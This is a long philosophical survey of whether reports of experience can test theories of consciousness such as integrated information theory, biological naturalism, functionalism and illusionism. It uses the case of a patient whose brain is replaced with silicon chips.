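Integrated information theory (IIT) began with work that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published in 2004. Its supporters start from features they think every experience has, such as being a single whole, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. A system's present state limits which states it could have been in a moment ago and which it could enter next. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory's central measure, Φ (phi), is the amount of this cause-and-effect structure that disappears when one divides the system into parts in the way that preserves the most of it. According to the theory, if some division preserves all of the structure, Φ is zero and the system has no experience as a whole. If Φ is above zero, the theory holds that the pattern of causes and effects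 determines what the experience is like.

While the signal is on, A and B each affect the other's next state. Separating them destroys information about both, so according to IIT the pair has some experience, though presumably very little. The loop-free copy has a Φ of zero, because one can always divide it so that the later components have no effect on the earlier ones.

Many people will doubt that two switches experience anything. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defends IIT on this point by arguing that any complete theory must count some very simple system as conscious, and that adding a minimum size just to avoid an uncomfortable result would be arbitrary. Either way, the testing problem doesn't depend on the size of the network.

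### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment can support IIT, or Lamme's theory that local feedback produces visual experience. Their argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in this field those measurements depend on people's reports.
2. For any system with loops, there is a loop-free system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two systems apart without measuring what happens inside them.
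4. Researchers can't treat particular brain activity as a sign of experience from the start, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

If supporters of IIT allow that the loop-free system might be conscious, their theory is false, because it implies that the system has no experience. Doerig and colleagues say that supporters who insist the system is unconscious have no reason except the theory itself, which puts the theory outside science.

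Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a loop-free implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals those areas did, so the patient still says that she enjoys the sound of the rain. Any hearing test would give the same results as before the operation. But that part of her brain no longer has the loops that are essential for experience according to IIT and Lamme's theory.

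Unlike this implant, the chips in Chalmers's thought experiment replace neurons one for one and therefore preserve the loops. The patient with the loop-free implant is not a functional isomorph of her earlier self, so organisational invariance doesn't imply that her experience survived. IIT is compatible with experience in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. So whether IIT predicts a loss of experience depends on how the surgeon wires the chips.

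IIT can also imply that a system misreports which experience it is having. Doerig and colleagues describe a loop-free network that performs the rivalry task and reports seeing a cat. An engineer inserts a looped network with the structure that IIT associates with the smell of ham, then adds a loop-free network that cancels the looped network's effect on the output. According to IIT, the whole system now smells ham while still reporting that it sees a cat.

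The claim that IIT would be outside science is too strong. General relativity has implications about the inside of a black hole, and nobody who went in to check them could send back a report. Physicists still accept the theory because it has passed many tests elsewhere. Supporters of IIT could likewise test their theory on ordinary people and then apply it to loop-free systems.

Tests on people would have to show that loops themselves matter, and not only what the loops do. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains may have loops because they allow a brain to do more with fewer neurons, which helps it fit inside a skull and limits its energy use. Loops could then be a good sign of consciousness in humans even if consciousness doesn't depend on them. Reports from ordinary people don't show whether consciousness depends on the loops or on their functions, because ordinary brains have both.

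### Inference and prediction

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the argument to almost any theory that predicts experience from what happens inside a system. They use two functions to describe an experiment. An inference function takes the subject's report, or other behaviour, and gives the experience the researcher concludes the subject is having. A prediction function takes data about the subject's brain and gives the experience, or range of experiences, that the theory allows. The theory fails the test if the inferred experience is not one of the predicted ones.

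Suppose that a certain pattern of flashes from the lamp counts as a report of experience. A researcher who trusts it will infer that both the looped system and its copy are conscious:

| System | Inferred from the lamp | Predicted by IIT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Experience | Experience | Match |
| Copy | Experience | No experience | Clash |

Because the researcher is using only the lamp, she has to infer the same thing about both systems. The predictions for the two systems differ, so at least one must clash with her inference. If she infers that neither system has any experience, the clash is with the prediction for the looped system.

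Kleiner and Hoel call swapping one system for another in this way a substitution. Their proof requires that the internal data can vary while the report stays the same, and that for every prediction the theory makes about one system, it makes an incompatible prediction about another. If both conditions hold, a substitution exists for every possible report, so either the theory is false or every inference from reports is wrong. This affects many theories besides IIT, since one could also replace a brain with a computer that gave the same answers.

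The proof assumes that a researcher must draw the same conclusion from the same report, whatever produced it. One could reject this and trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel answer that researchers would then have to ignore an octopus that behaved as if it were in pain if their theory implied it felt nothing. They add that substitutions may be possible within human brains, for example when researchers stimulate them with magnetic pulses.

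Their answer is convincing against a rule that gives no weight to anything non-human. But a researcher could take an octopus's behaviour seriously and still give much less weight to flashes from a lamp, because the octopus shares some of her biology and evolutionary history. If the strength of an inference depends partly on what is inside the system, a theory is no longer refuted when its prediction conflicts with a very unfamiliar system's report. The conflict may only show that the researcher shouldn't have trusted the report.

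### Theories that no report could contradict

A theorist could try to avoid these clashes by basing his predictions on the reports, for example by holding that people experience exactly what they report. When the person in the rivalry experiment presses the button for "cat", the researcher infers that she sees a cat, and the theorist predicts the same. They would also agree if she pressed the button for "house".

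When the report determines the data used for the prediction, Kleiner and Hoel call the two strictly dependent. They prove that a theory with strictly dependent data is either already false or impossible to falsify. Someone who knew which answers were possible could work out, without testing anyone, whether the theory would pass. Kleiner and Hoel think this applies to behaviourism, which equates consciousness with behaviour, and arguably to global workspace theory.

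Global workspace theory is a less clear case. Its supporters usually predict experience from brain activity that spreads over long distances, and that activity could occur without the expected report. A researcher could then find a clash between prediction and report, but the theory would also be open to substitutions. Doerig and colleagues think the theory escapes the unfolding argument. They describe a loop-free network that copies information from each layer to the next, so that other processes can use it at any time. If sharing information is what matters, this network does it as well as one with loops.

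Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that Kleiner and Hoel's proof doesn't apply to a broad class of theories based on function, because these theories allow no substitutions. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) gives a new version of the dilemma that does cover them. In this version, a system is replaced with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory's predictions change, they will clash with what researchers infer from the unchanged outputs. If they stay the same, the theory is trivial, because its predictions depend only on the observations used to test it and not on the details of the original system.

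Kleiner and Hoel hope for something in between, which they call lenient dependency. The report would limit what a theory could predict without completely determining the prediction. They know of no existing theory that works this way.

Kleiner and Hoel also explain why other sciences don't have this problem. To test a theory of temperature, a physicist can measure how fast molecules are moving and separately read a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. In consciousness research, the brain scan and the report both depend on the subject's physical state, and nothing responds separately to the experience. They note that this would change if experience affected the body in ways that physical causes alone didn't explain.

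### Testing on people first

Albantakis thinks the unfolding argument overlooks how a theory of consciousness gets its support. Healthy adults know from their own case that they have experiences, so researchers can start with their reports as a reliable basis for a theory, then apply it to systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust. An unfolded system would make the same statements, but nobody would have confirmed them through first-person experience. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes a similar reply from other defenders of IIT, who think it fair to give weight to what we already know about the inside of a human brain.

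This makes IIT testable in ordinary people. Albantakis says the theory explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience even though it has more neurons than the cortex. Its connections mostly run in one direction, and its parts work separately. She says the theory also predicts that neurons that aren't firing can still contribute to an experience, as long as they are able to fire and affect others, and that changing the connections between neurons can change an experience even if their activity stays the same. Researchers can test both predictions against what people report.

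The best-known evidence comes from experiments that apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response. The response is simple and stays near the site of the pulse in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, but is more varied and spreads further when people are awake. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider this an important achievement, useful for assessing patients with brain injuries. But they say the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too.

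They also point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The result depends on how one divides the system into components, what counts as a component's state and how long each time step lasts. IIT's supporters say the correct choices are the ones that maximise integration, but Barrett and colleagues think Φ is still not well defined for real systems. Researchers who say they have measured Φ have measured a simpler quantity that they expect to behave similarly.

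Supporters of IIT can also appeal to how much the theory explains. Visual experience seems spread out in space, with regions that overlap, touch and contain one another. Barrett and colleagues describe a model in which neurons form a grid and each connected group of neurons corresponds to a region of the visual field. The groups overlap in the same pattern as the regions. They say no other major theory has a developed explanation of this spatial quality. This is a reason to take IIT seriously that doesn't depend on any machine's report of its experience, though a rival theory might later explain the same quality by what the grid does.

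In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer critics by arguing that supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) can't rely on human reports either. If the same words could come from a system with any experience or none, then on IIT experience has no effect on what people say. This would undermine the reports from which supporters derived the theory.

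### A simulated network and its computer

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works out what IIT implies about a computer that simulates another system. Its example, as Chandaria and colleagues describe it, is a four-component network with feedback loops. The network has a Φ of 391.25 on IIT's scale of information. The computer that simulates it has 117 components and always gives the same output, but its Φ is less than 6.

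The computer has more components, but most affect only a few others, and influence flows mainly in one direction. Findlay and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. They conclude that, according to integrated information theory, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without reproducing the person's experience.

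These calculations show what IIT implies, not whether it is true. Someone who thinks that function is enough for experience will see the computer's low Φ as a reason to doubt that Φ measures consciousness. The computer's outputs can't settle the disagreement, because both views predict the same outputs.

The example may also challenge functionalism less than it appears to. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the network and the computer produce the same outputs by different steps, so a functionalist who cares about those steps could agree that the two might differ in experience. But Albantakis says that two systems can go through the same sequence of overall states and still differ on IIT, because their components interact differently. Chalmers also thinks that the single tiny worker could preserve a brain's organisation, and a computer that records each neuron's state does much the same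 job. He and the supporters of IIT therefore do disagree about whether some simulations are conscious.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) turns this disagreement into a version of neural replacement. Tiny devices in a person's brain send its signals to an outside computer, which gradually takes over the work of the neurons and their connections. IIT implies that the person's experience fades because the physical loops disappear, yet he keeps insisting that he is conscious. Shanahan makes Tononi the patient and calls the fully simulated version Twin Tononi.

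Shanahan then imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to undergo torture while the computer is running his brain. Technicians would erase the memory before switching him back to his own neurons. If IIT is true, Tononi would feel nothing and remember nothing, so he would have no reason to refuse. Shanahan thinks even the most dedicated supporter of IIT would refuse. He is probably right, but a supporter could do so without being inconsistent. Someone who was 95% sure of the theory would still face a 5% chance of being tortured, and most people would want much more than $10,000 for that.

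### Roles and what realises them

IIT makes experience depend on a pattern of causes and effects, which silicon could share. In a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Block argues that experience might depend instead on the physical mechanism that produces such a pattern. He calls the pattern a role and the mechanism its realiser. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, but they break because of different internal structures. Knowing that they are fragile is enough to pack them safely, but clearing up the pieces safely also requires knowing which one breaks into sharp pieces.

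A neuron's role includes firing in response to certain signals. Its realiser, the physical processes that carry out this role, includes the movement of charged particles through its outer membrane and the release of chemicals. Many theories of consciousness assume that the role is enough for experience. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block thinks these theories neglect the possibility that the biological processes beneath the brain's computations are necessary too. If so, a chip could have all the same effects on neighbouring neurons as the neuron it replaced and still lack something experience depends on.

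One difficulty is that a realiser has parts with roles of their own. A channel in a neuron's membrane opens when the voltage changes, and a more detailed chip could copy that too. Block accepts that some of these lower-level processes may be computations, but answers that at some level below them there are processes that aren't. This shows that a computational copy would leave something out, but not that experience depends on it, since digestion and hair growth also involve processes that aren't computations.

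His distinction gives the biological view a more definite subject than "living tissue". Scientists could ask which mechanisms inside neurons are present whenever people are conscious and absent when they aren't. But they would again be studying brains in which the mechanisms and their roles usually occur together. If they replaced a mechanism with one that had exactly the same effects on the rest of the brain, the patient's report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

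In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth considers the view that consciousness may depend on life itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, describe one reason for connecting consciousness with life. A living body must keep its temperature, chemistry and energy within certain limits to survive. On this view, conscious experience grows out of that constant self-regulation, which may make that experience stable.

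Block's suggestion could be true even if only one chemical process mattered, and engineers might be able to build that process into an artificial device. A view that ties experience to staying alive would require much more of the device. People who hold this view could still disagree about whether the patient with a silicon brain is conscious. Her chips would still control her breathing and heartbeat, so she might be conscious if what matters is regulating a living body. But she might not be if the tissue that supports her experience has to keep itself alive, since her chips don't grow, feed or repair themselves.

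### An argument from other species

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that humans are unlikely to be among the few species made of the right material. Their argument doesn't use the patient's report. They call it Copernican because it starts from the idea that we should not assume, without good reason, that we occupy a special position.

Suppose a thousand species across the universe communicate, cooperate and pursue complicated goals, with a hundred made of each of ten materials. A species chosen at random has a 10% chance of being conscious if only one material supports experience, and is certain to be conscious if all ten do. If someone gives these two hypotheses even odds and treats humans as a random choice from the thousand, the fact that humans are conscious favours the hypothesis that all ten materials support experience by 10 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to about 91%.

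If this argument works, it supports the view that experience can occur in a variety of materials, but it doesn't show that silicon is one of them. Life elsewhere might use materials that differ from ours but are still much more like living cells than like computer chips. The argument also concerns species that evolved their abilities, whereas engineers would design the patient's chips to reproduce human signals.

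A more basic objection is that humans were not chosen at random, because only a conscious being can notice that it is conscious and wonder how common that is. If one material in ten supports experience, every conscious being who asks the question will belong to one of the hundred conscious species. The observation that we are conscious would then be certain on both hypotheses, and the probability would stay at 50%. Similarly, astronomers don't infer that most planets have liquid water just because ours does, since we could hardly have evolved on a planet without it.

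Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that this explains how we might be among a lucky few, but gives no reason to think that anyone is unlucky. They can still say that it is simpler not to divide species that behave similarly into conscious and unconscious ones. How much this simplicity should count depends on whether there is independent evidence that the material matters to consciousness, which Block and Seth think biology might provide.

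## The ordinary human speaker and whether the argument proves too much

When an ordinary person looks at a tomato and says "I see red", her words also have a complete physical explanation. Light reaches her eyes, signals travel through her visual cortex to the areas that control speech, and her muscles produce the sentence. A scientist could trace every step without mentioning how red looks to her. If such an explanation makes the silicon patient's words worthless as evidence of experience, it seems to make hers worthless too, along with everyone else's reports of colours and headaches. Many people would conclude that the argument about the patient must contain a mistake.

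### What a physical explanation leaves open

A report can be evidence even if it has a complete physical explanation. Physics fully explains a thermometer's reading, but the reading is good evidence of the temperature because it would have been different on a colder day. The patient's report fails as evidence of his experience because he would have said the same thing if his experience had disappeared.

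The value of an ordinary person's report therefore depends on which possibilities a listener wants to rule out. Suppose a stranger looks at a tomato and says she sees red. Before she speaks, the listener thinks she probably has normal colour vision. She might be colour-blind, in which case she would have only a 10% chance of calling this tomato red. The listener also allows a tiny chance that she is a zombie, with a normal human brain but no experience.

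| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of "I see red" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal colour experience | 95% | 100% | about 99.4% |
| Colour-blindness | 4.9% | 10% | about 0.5% |
| No experience at all | 0.1% | 100% | about 0.1% |

The stranger's report makes colour-blindness much less likely, so it is useful evidence. But before she spoke, normal experience was 950 times as probable as no experience, and her report doesn't change that ratio.

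The argument about the patient applies to everyone, but its conclusion is narrower than the objection suggests. It shows only that nobody's words can establish that a brain working as theirs does has any experience. The listener therefore needs some other reason for making the last figure in the table so small. Her own apparent knowledge that she isn't a zombie doesn't seem to provide one, because her brain produced that belief too, and a zombie with the same brain would apparently hold it just as firmly.

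### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

Chalmers described this difficulty in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and called it the paradox of phenomenal judgement. Physical processes in his brain explain everything he says and, on the functional account, everything he judges, including that he is conscious. He also thinks that no description of physical processes can explain why experience exists. So one can explain why he claims to be conscious without mentioning consciousness. A zombie twin, physically identical to him but without experience, would write the same book about consciousness for the same physical reasons.

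Someone who thinks experience is a physical process will answer that a full account of the brain includes experience, even if it uses only the vocabulary of neuroscience. But a biological view faces a version of the same problem. If experience is a pattern of activity in living tissue, the pattern of signals is enough to produce the belief "I see red", while whether the belief is true also depends on the tissue being alive.

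Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, turned the difficulty into a research programme. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes give rise to experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. The meta-problem concerns statements such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" more than everyday ones such as "I'm in pain". Scientists know in principle how to explain a statement by finding the mechanism that produces it. For example, neuroscientists could look for the brain processes behind people's beliefs about consciousness, and programmers could try to build systems that make the same statements.

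If the mechanism produced our beliefs about consciousness and consciousness played no part, critics could say that we have no good reason to hold those beliefs. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Suppose a child believes there is a monster under her bed, and her parents discover that the belief came from a noisy pipe and a frightening story. Her belief then gives them no reason to think there is a monster, and if there were one, she would be right only by coincidence.

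Chalmers takes debunking arguments seriously, but he thinks consciousness is real and expects it to be closely connected to the mechanisms that produce reports about it. He recalls arguing in his first serious article on the subject, in 1987, that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and find this puzzling. He concluded that a convincing theory has to count machines as conscious. He may have thought so because a theory that made our statements true and the machines' false would seem to make us right by luck.

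Anyone who thinks the silicon patient has lost his experience faces the same difficulty. On that view, the patient and an unaltered person reach the same belief by the same steps, but only the unaltered person is right. A defender of the biological view can answer that introspection evolved in living brains, where the signals and the experience always occurred together, so it is no accident that ordinary people are usually right. This reasonably explains their accuracy, but it assumes that they have experiences, which is what the objector wants shown.

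### Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge

In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor suggested that a state might do everything pain does without feeling like anything. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, replied that if this were possible, nobody could know that they had feelings. His argument has these steps:

1. Suppose a state could have all the effects of pain without feeling like anything.
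2. Pain normally makes a person believe that she has an unpleasant feeling. A state with all the same effects would produce this belief too.
3. So the presence or absence of the feeling would make no difference to what the state does.
4. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to what anything does.
5. So nobody could know that they have feelings.
6. But people do know this.
7. So a state with all the effects of pain must feel like something.

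If the argument works, the silicon patient can't have lost all experience. Shoemaker thinks such a loss is logically impossible, whereas Chalmers says only that the laws of nature rule it out. But Shoemaker allows that two people with the same functional organisation might experience colours differently. His argument would therefore show that the patient still has some experience when he looks at a tomato, but not that he experiences red.

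The fourth step relies on a causal theory of knowledge, under which someone knows that there is a cup on the table because the cup affects her eyes. Shoemaker assumes only that when people talk about how they feel, they are talking about something they can know. He says he isn't assuming that a claim is meaningless if nobody can check it.

Shoemaker also considers whether a brain scan could reveal that someone had no feelings. Suppose a man seemed to be in pain, but the scan showed that he was never in the brain state that other people are in when they are in pain. To conclude that he felt nothing, the others would have to know that their own brain state came with a feeling. Their only evidence would be their behaviour and introspection, and the man has the same evidence about himself. Shoemaker concludes that if this evidence is enough to show that the others have feelings, it is enough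 in the man's case too, despite the difference in their brains. If Shoemaker is right, doctors who find chips in the patient's head have no reason to doubt that the patient still has experiences.

### Block's hydraulic computer

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, agrees that people know about their feelings and doesn't object to a reasonable causal theory of knowledge. He objects to the third step. He argues that even if there could be "ersatz pain", which has the same effects as pain but no feeling, it doesn't follow that the feeling does nothing in people whose pain is real.

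He compares pain with the fluid in a hydraulic computer, which works by moving that fluid. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without fluid, but the fluid still makes a difference to the hydraulic one. Similarly, the feeling of pain might be what makes a person cry out, even if something else would make another being cry out. Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, gives the example of power stations, some of which use falling water and others uranium. A description that mentions only the electricity leaves out important differences.

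Block suspects that Shoemaker thinks of feelings as being like the colour of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. The computer would work the same way whether the wires were red or green, so nobody could tell their colour from what it did. But someone who believes in ersatz pain can reject this picture and compare feelings with the fluid instead.

Block traces the mistake to an ambiguity in "the feeling makes no difference." This might mean that a person's own pain could lose its feeling and keep all its effects. We couldn't know about such a feeling, but the possibility of ersatz pain doesn't imply that ours is like this. The phrase might instead mean only that a different state, one without the feeling, could have the same effects, which does follow from the possibility of ersatz pain. But then the fourth step would have to say that we can't know about a feeling if anything else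 could have had the same effects, and Block thinks this begs the question.

So even if the silicon patient has lost his experience of red, it may have caused his reports before the operation.

In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, a reply to Block, Shoemaker stresses that functionalism would fail as a general philosophy of mind if a state without any feeling could do everything that pain does. His best defence is to grant that feelings may have effects and ask again how people know they have them.

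Suppose a hydraulic computer prints "I contain fluid" whenever the pressure in a certain pipe is high, and its electrical copy prints the same sentence whenever the corresponding voltage is high. The fluid causes the hydraulic computer's message, which is true. But the electrical computer goes through the same steps and prints something false, so it is hard to see how the hydraulic computer could know that it contains fluid. Real and ersatz pain would likewise produce the same belief, so a person couldn't tell them apart by introspection, and Shoemaker had already argued that no other evidence could distinguish them.

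One can answer that knowledge doesn't usually require ruling out every perfect imitation. A birdwatcher can know that she is looking at a robin even if she couldn't tell it from a perfect mechanical one, as long as no mechanical robins are nearby. Similarly, a person might know that she is in pain because pain is what normally causes that belief in humans. This may be enough for the ordinary speaker, but it doesn't help the silicon patient, because we don't know whether his beliefs still have their normal cause.

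Block is right that the third step doesn't follow from the first two. But his comparison with the hydraulic computer doesn't explain how anyone knows that her own pain is the real kind, so Shoemaker still has a good question.

### Molecules that change all the time

Chalmers raises a similar worry when he discusses the switch between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. In an ordinary brain, molecules constantly move around and atoms come and go while the neurons keep doing the same work. Evolution has probably made that work reliable, because animals depend on it to survive, but there was no selection pressure to keep anything else about the neurons constant. If experience depended on the neurons' material as well as their work, a tomato might look red one moment and blue the next, and nobody would notice.

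He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should change a person's experience if these smaller changes don't. He thinks the only principled line is between changes that affect function and changes that don't.

A defender of the biological view can reply that experience depends on the kind of material in the brain, not on particular atoms. Mogensen's comparison between experience and water illustrates this. The molecules in a river change from hour to hour, but the river still contains water because the new molecules are also H₂O. Similarly, when a neuron replaces a worn-out protein with a new copy, the kind of material stays the same, but it changes when a surgeon replaces the neuron with a chip. Someone who holds this view should therefore expect colours to look the same through ordinary changes in the brain.

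This is a good answer to Chalmers, but it doesn't remove the worry completely. Suppose that as a woman ages, her neurons send the same signals using a different mix of proteins. Her experience of colour will stay the same if experience requires only living neurons, but it might change if experience requires a particular mix of proteins. She wouldn't notice the change, because her judgements would be the same either way. The more biological detail someone thinks experience depends on, the more seriously they have to take the possibility that ordinary people's colour experiences change unnoticed.

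### Why trust the ordinary speaker

There are at least four ways to answer the objection that the argument about the patient makes everyone's reports worthless. They have different consequences for the patient:

| Reply | The ordinary speaker's report | The silicon patient's report |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Trustworthy, because her brain is like the listener's | Less trustworthy, because his brain is like the listener's only in organisation |
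| Acquaintance | Expresses something she knows directly | Expresses knowledge only if his experience survived, and nobody else can tell |
| Functionalism | True, because her brain has the right organisation | True for the same reason |
| Illusionism | True about what her brain does, but false if it means that she has some further private quality | True or false in the same ways as hers |

### People who share the listener's biology

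In the reply from analogy, the listener reasons from her own case, as Searle did about his dog. She knows that she sees red when she looks at a tomato. Other people have the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history, so she has good reason to think that they see red too. This is why she could give the stranger only a 0.1% chance of having no experience.

The listener has less in common with a patient whose whole brain is silicon than with an ordinary speaker. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the right organisation is enough for experience, and a 40% chance that experience also requires living neurons. An ordinary speaker has both the organisation and the neurons, so she can be almost certain that he sees red when he says he does. The silicon patient has only the organisation, so she should be only 60% confident when he says the same thing. She can therefore doubt the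 patient without doubting everyone else.

The reply doesn't show that the patient has lost anything, because the 60% comes only from her view of what experience depends on.

Its main weakness is that it generalises from a single case. Someone who opens one sealed box and finds a coin shouldn't be sure that every similar box contains one, though she can be more confident if they all came from the same factory. One case also can't show whether consciousness depends on organisation or living tissue, since the listener's brain has both. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block says that many philosophers, including himself, believe that consciousness is real and has a scientific nature, but that these commitments "do not fit together comfortably". The silicon patient illustrates the difficulty, because if both commitments are true, it seems there should be a fact about whether he is conscious,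 but the listener can't work out what it is from her evidence about ordinary people.

Analogy also takes for granted that the listener knows about her own experience, which is what Shoemaker asked her to explain.

### Knowing an experience by having it

People normally seem to know that they have a headache just by having it, not by hearing themselves complain. Philosophers call this direct awareness acquaintance. *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (Shabasson, 2024) quotes Joseph Levine's statement that qualia "necessitate awareness of them". It also quotes Philip Goff, who says that there is nothing to a feeling except how it feels, and that anyone who feels it knows how it feels.

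Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary to explain what is special about beliefs of this kind. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has only seen black and white. She can already think of the experience of red indirectly, as the one that red things usually cause in people. When she finally sees something red, she learns what that experience is like and can think of it directly. Like others who hold containment views of introspection, Chalmers argues that the experience itself is part of this new way of thinking, so a being with no experience could not have the same belief.

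If this is correct, Shoemaker's second step is wrong. A state without feeling would produce only something with the same functional role as the belief that real pain produces, not the belief itself. Chalmers does say that a zombie makes the same judgments as a conscious person, but he explains in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* that this is true only because of how he uses the word "judgment". The dissertation *Phenomenal Qualities as Neurofunctional States* also argues that a person can have a limited guarantee against being wrong about her feelings even if her functional twin has none.

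Macpherson defends a similar view by comparing introspection with sight. Some philosophers think that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, even if the person can't tell them apart. Macpherson doesn't accept this about sight, but she thinks something like it is true of introspection. When a conscious person introspects, her experience is part of her evidence. A zombie would be just as convinced that it was conscious but would lack this evidence.

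Macpherson is dissatisfied with defences like the birdwatcher's when they concern a person's own mind. They imply that people know about their experience if certain conditions hold, but don't show whether those conditions hold. She thinks that if she were the only person on Earth who wasn't a zombie, she could still know that she was conscious, even though most people who believed this about themselves would be wrong.

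On this view, a silicon patient who still sees red knows that he does, but he can't pass this knowledge on to the doctors. An ordinary speaker can't prove her experience to anyone else either. Her listener knows by acquaintance that he has experiences himself, and analogy gives him a reason to think that other people are like him.

The drawback is that two people could reason in the same way and reach what seems to be the same conclusion, yet only one of them would have knowledge. Levine's claim is also a problem for anyone who thinks that experience would fade as chips replaced neurons. If people are always aware of their experiences, Joe, the half-silicon spectator, must be aware of pale pink while everything he thinks and says is about bright red. Someone who accepts Levine's claim must either say that this awareness doesn't affect Joe's thinking or agree with Chalmers that Joe's experience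 would not fade.

### Experience that comes with function

Functionalists can say that the scientist who explained the words "I see red" did mention the speaker's experience. In the strongest versions of the view, her experience is the state that makes her say those words, and the scientist described that state by what it does. The silicon patient is in the same functional state, so his report is true for the same reason as hers.

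Shoemaker's account of introspection fits this reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defines pain and the belief that one is in pain partly in terms of each other. Pain has to be a state that tends to make someone believe she is in pain, if she has the concept and considers the question. The belief has to be a state that pain directly causes. If this account is correct, it is no coincidence that people are right about their own pain. George Bealer has objected that the definition of pain is circular, since it mentions a belief whose definition mentions pain. Shoemaker and others have suggested ways to avoid the circle, but Bealer doubts that these work.

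Functionalism makes the patient's report true, but a doctor who doubted the theory would still learn nothing about his experience from hearing it.

The weaker version that Chalmers defends doesn't fully answer the objection. If it is correct, the patient's report is true, but a scientist can still explain the report without mentioning the patient's experience, so the paradox of phenomenal judgement remains. The stronger versions avoid the paradox, but their defenders have to explain why zombies seem conceivable if they are impossible. Defenders of any of these versions also have to accept strange candidates for experience, such as Block's population of China.

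### No further quality to lose

Illusionists accept much of the objection. If the way the brain represents itself explains everything people say about the look of red, they see no need to believe in a private quality that the reports describe. Keith Frankish has called this view illusionism, and Dennett, who defends a version of it, compares our idea of consciousness to a "user illusion" like a computer desktop. The folders help people use the computer, although there are no folders inside it. Similarly, the brain's simplified picture of its own activity makes seeing red seem to involve a special inner quality.

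The silicon patient's brain represents itself in the same way, so he has the same illusion. If "I see red" means that he can recognise the tomato's colour and respond to it, his report is as true as it was before the operation. If it means that he has a further private quality, the report is false, but it was also false before the operation, and it is false when anyone else makes it. Once the doctors know that the chips work, they have no further loss to look for.

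Illusionism is a simple way to avoid several difficulties. Illusionists don't have to explain how people know about the private qualities of their experience, or worry that changing molecules might alter those qualities. But accepting illusionism means denying something many people find more certain than any theory. Someone with a throbbing headache may accept that she is wrong about what pain is, but she will find it much harder to believe that her pain has no felt quality. Illusionists can answer that she really is in pain, if pain is a state that harms her and she badly wants to stop. They still have to explain how the brain creates such a convincing illusion, which Frankish calls the illusion problem.

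Chalmers says that if he were a materialist and thought the mind was wholly physical, he would be an illusionist. He rejects illusionism because he thinks explaining why people believe in consciousness doesn't explain consciousness itself. An illusionist can point out that a silicon copy of Chalmers would say the same. Chalmers can agree, because he doesn't base his belief that he is conscious on what he says.
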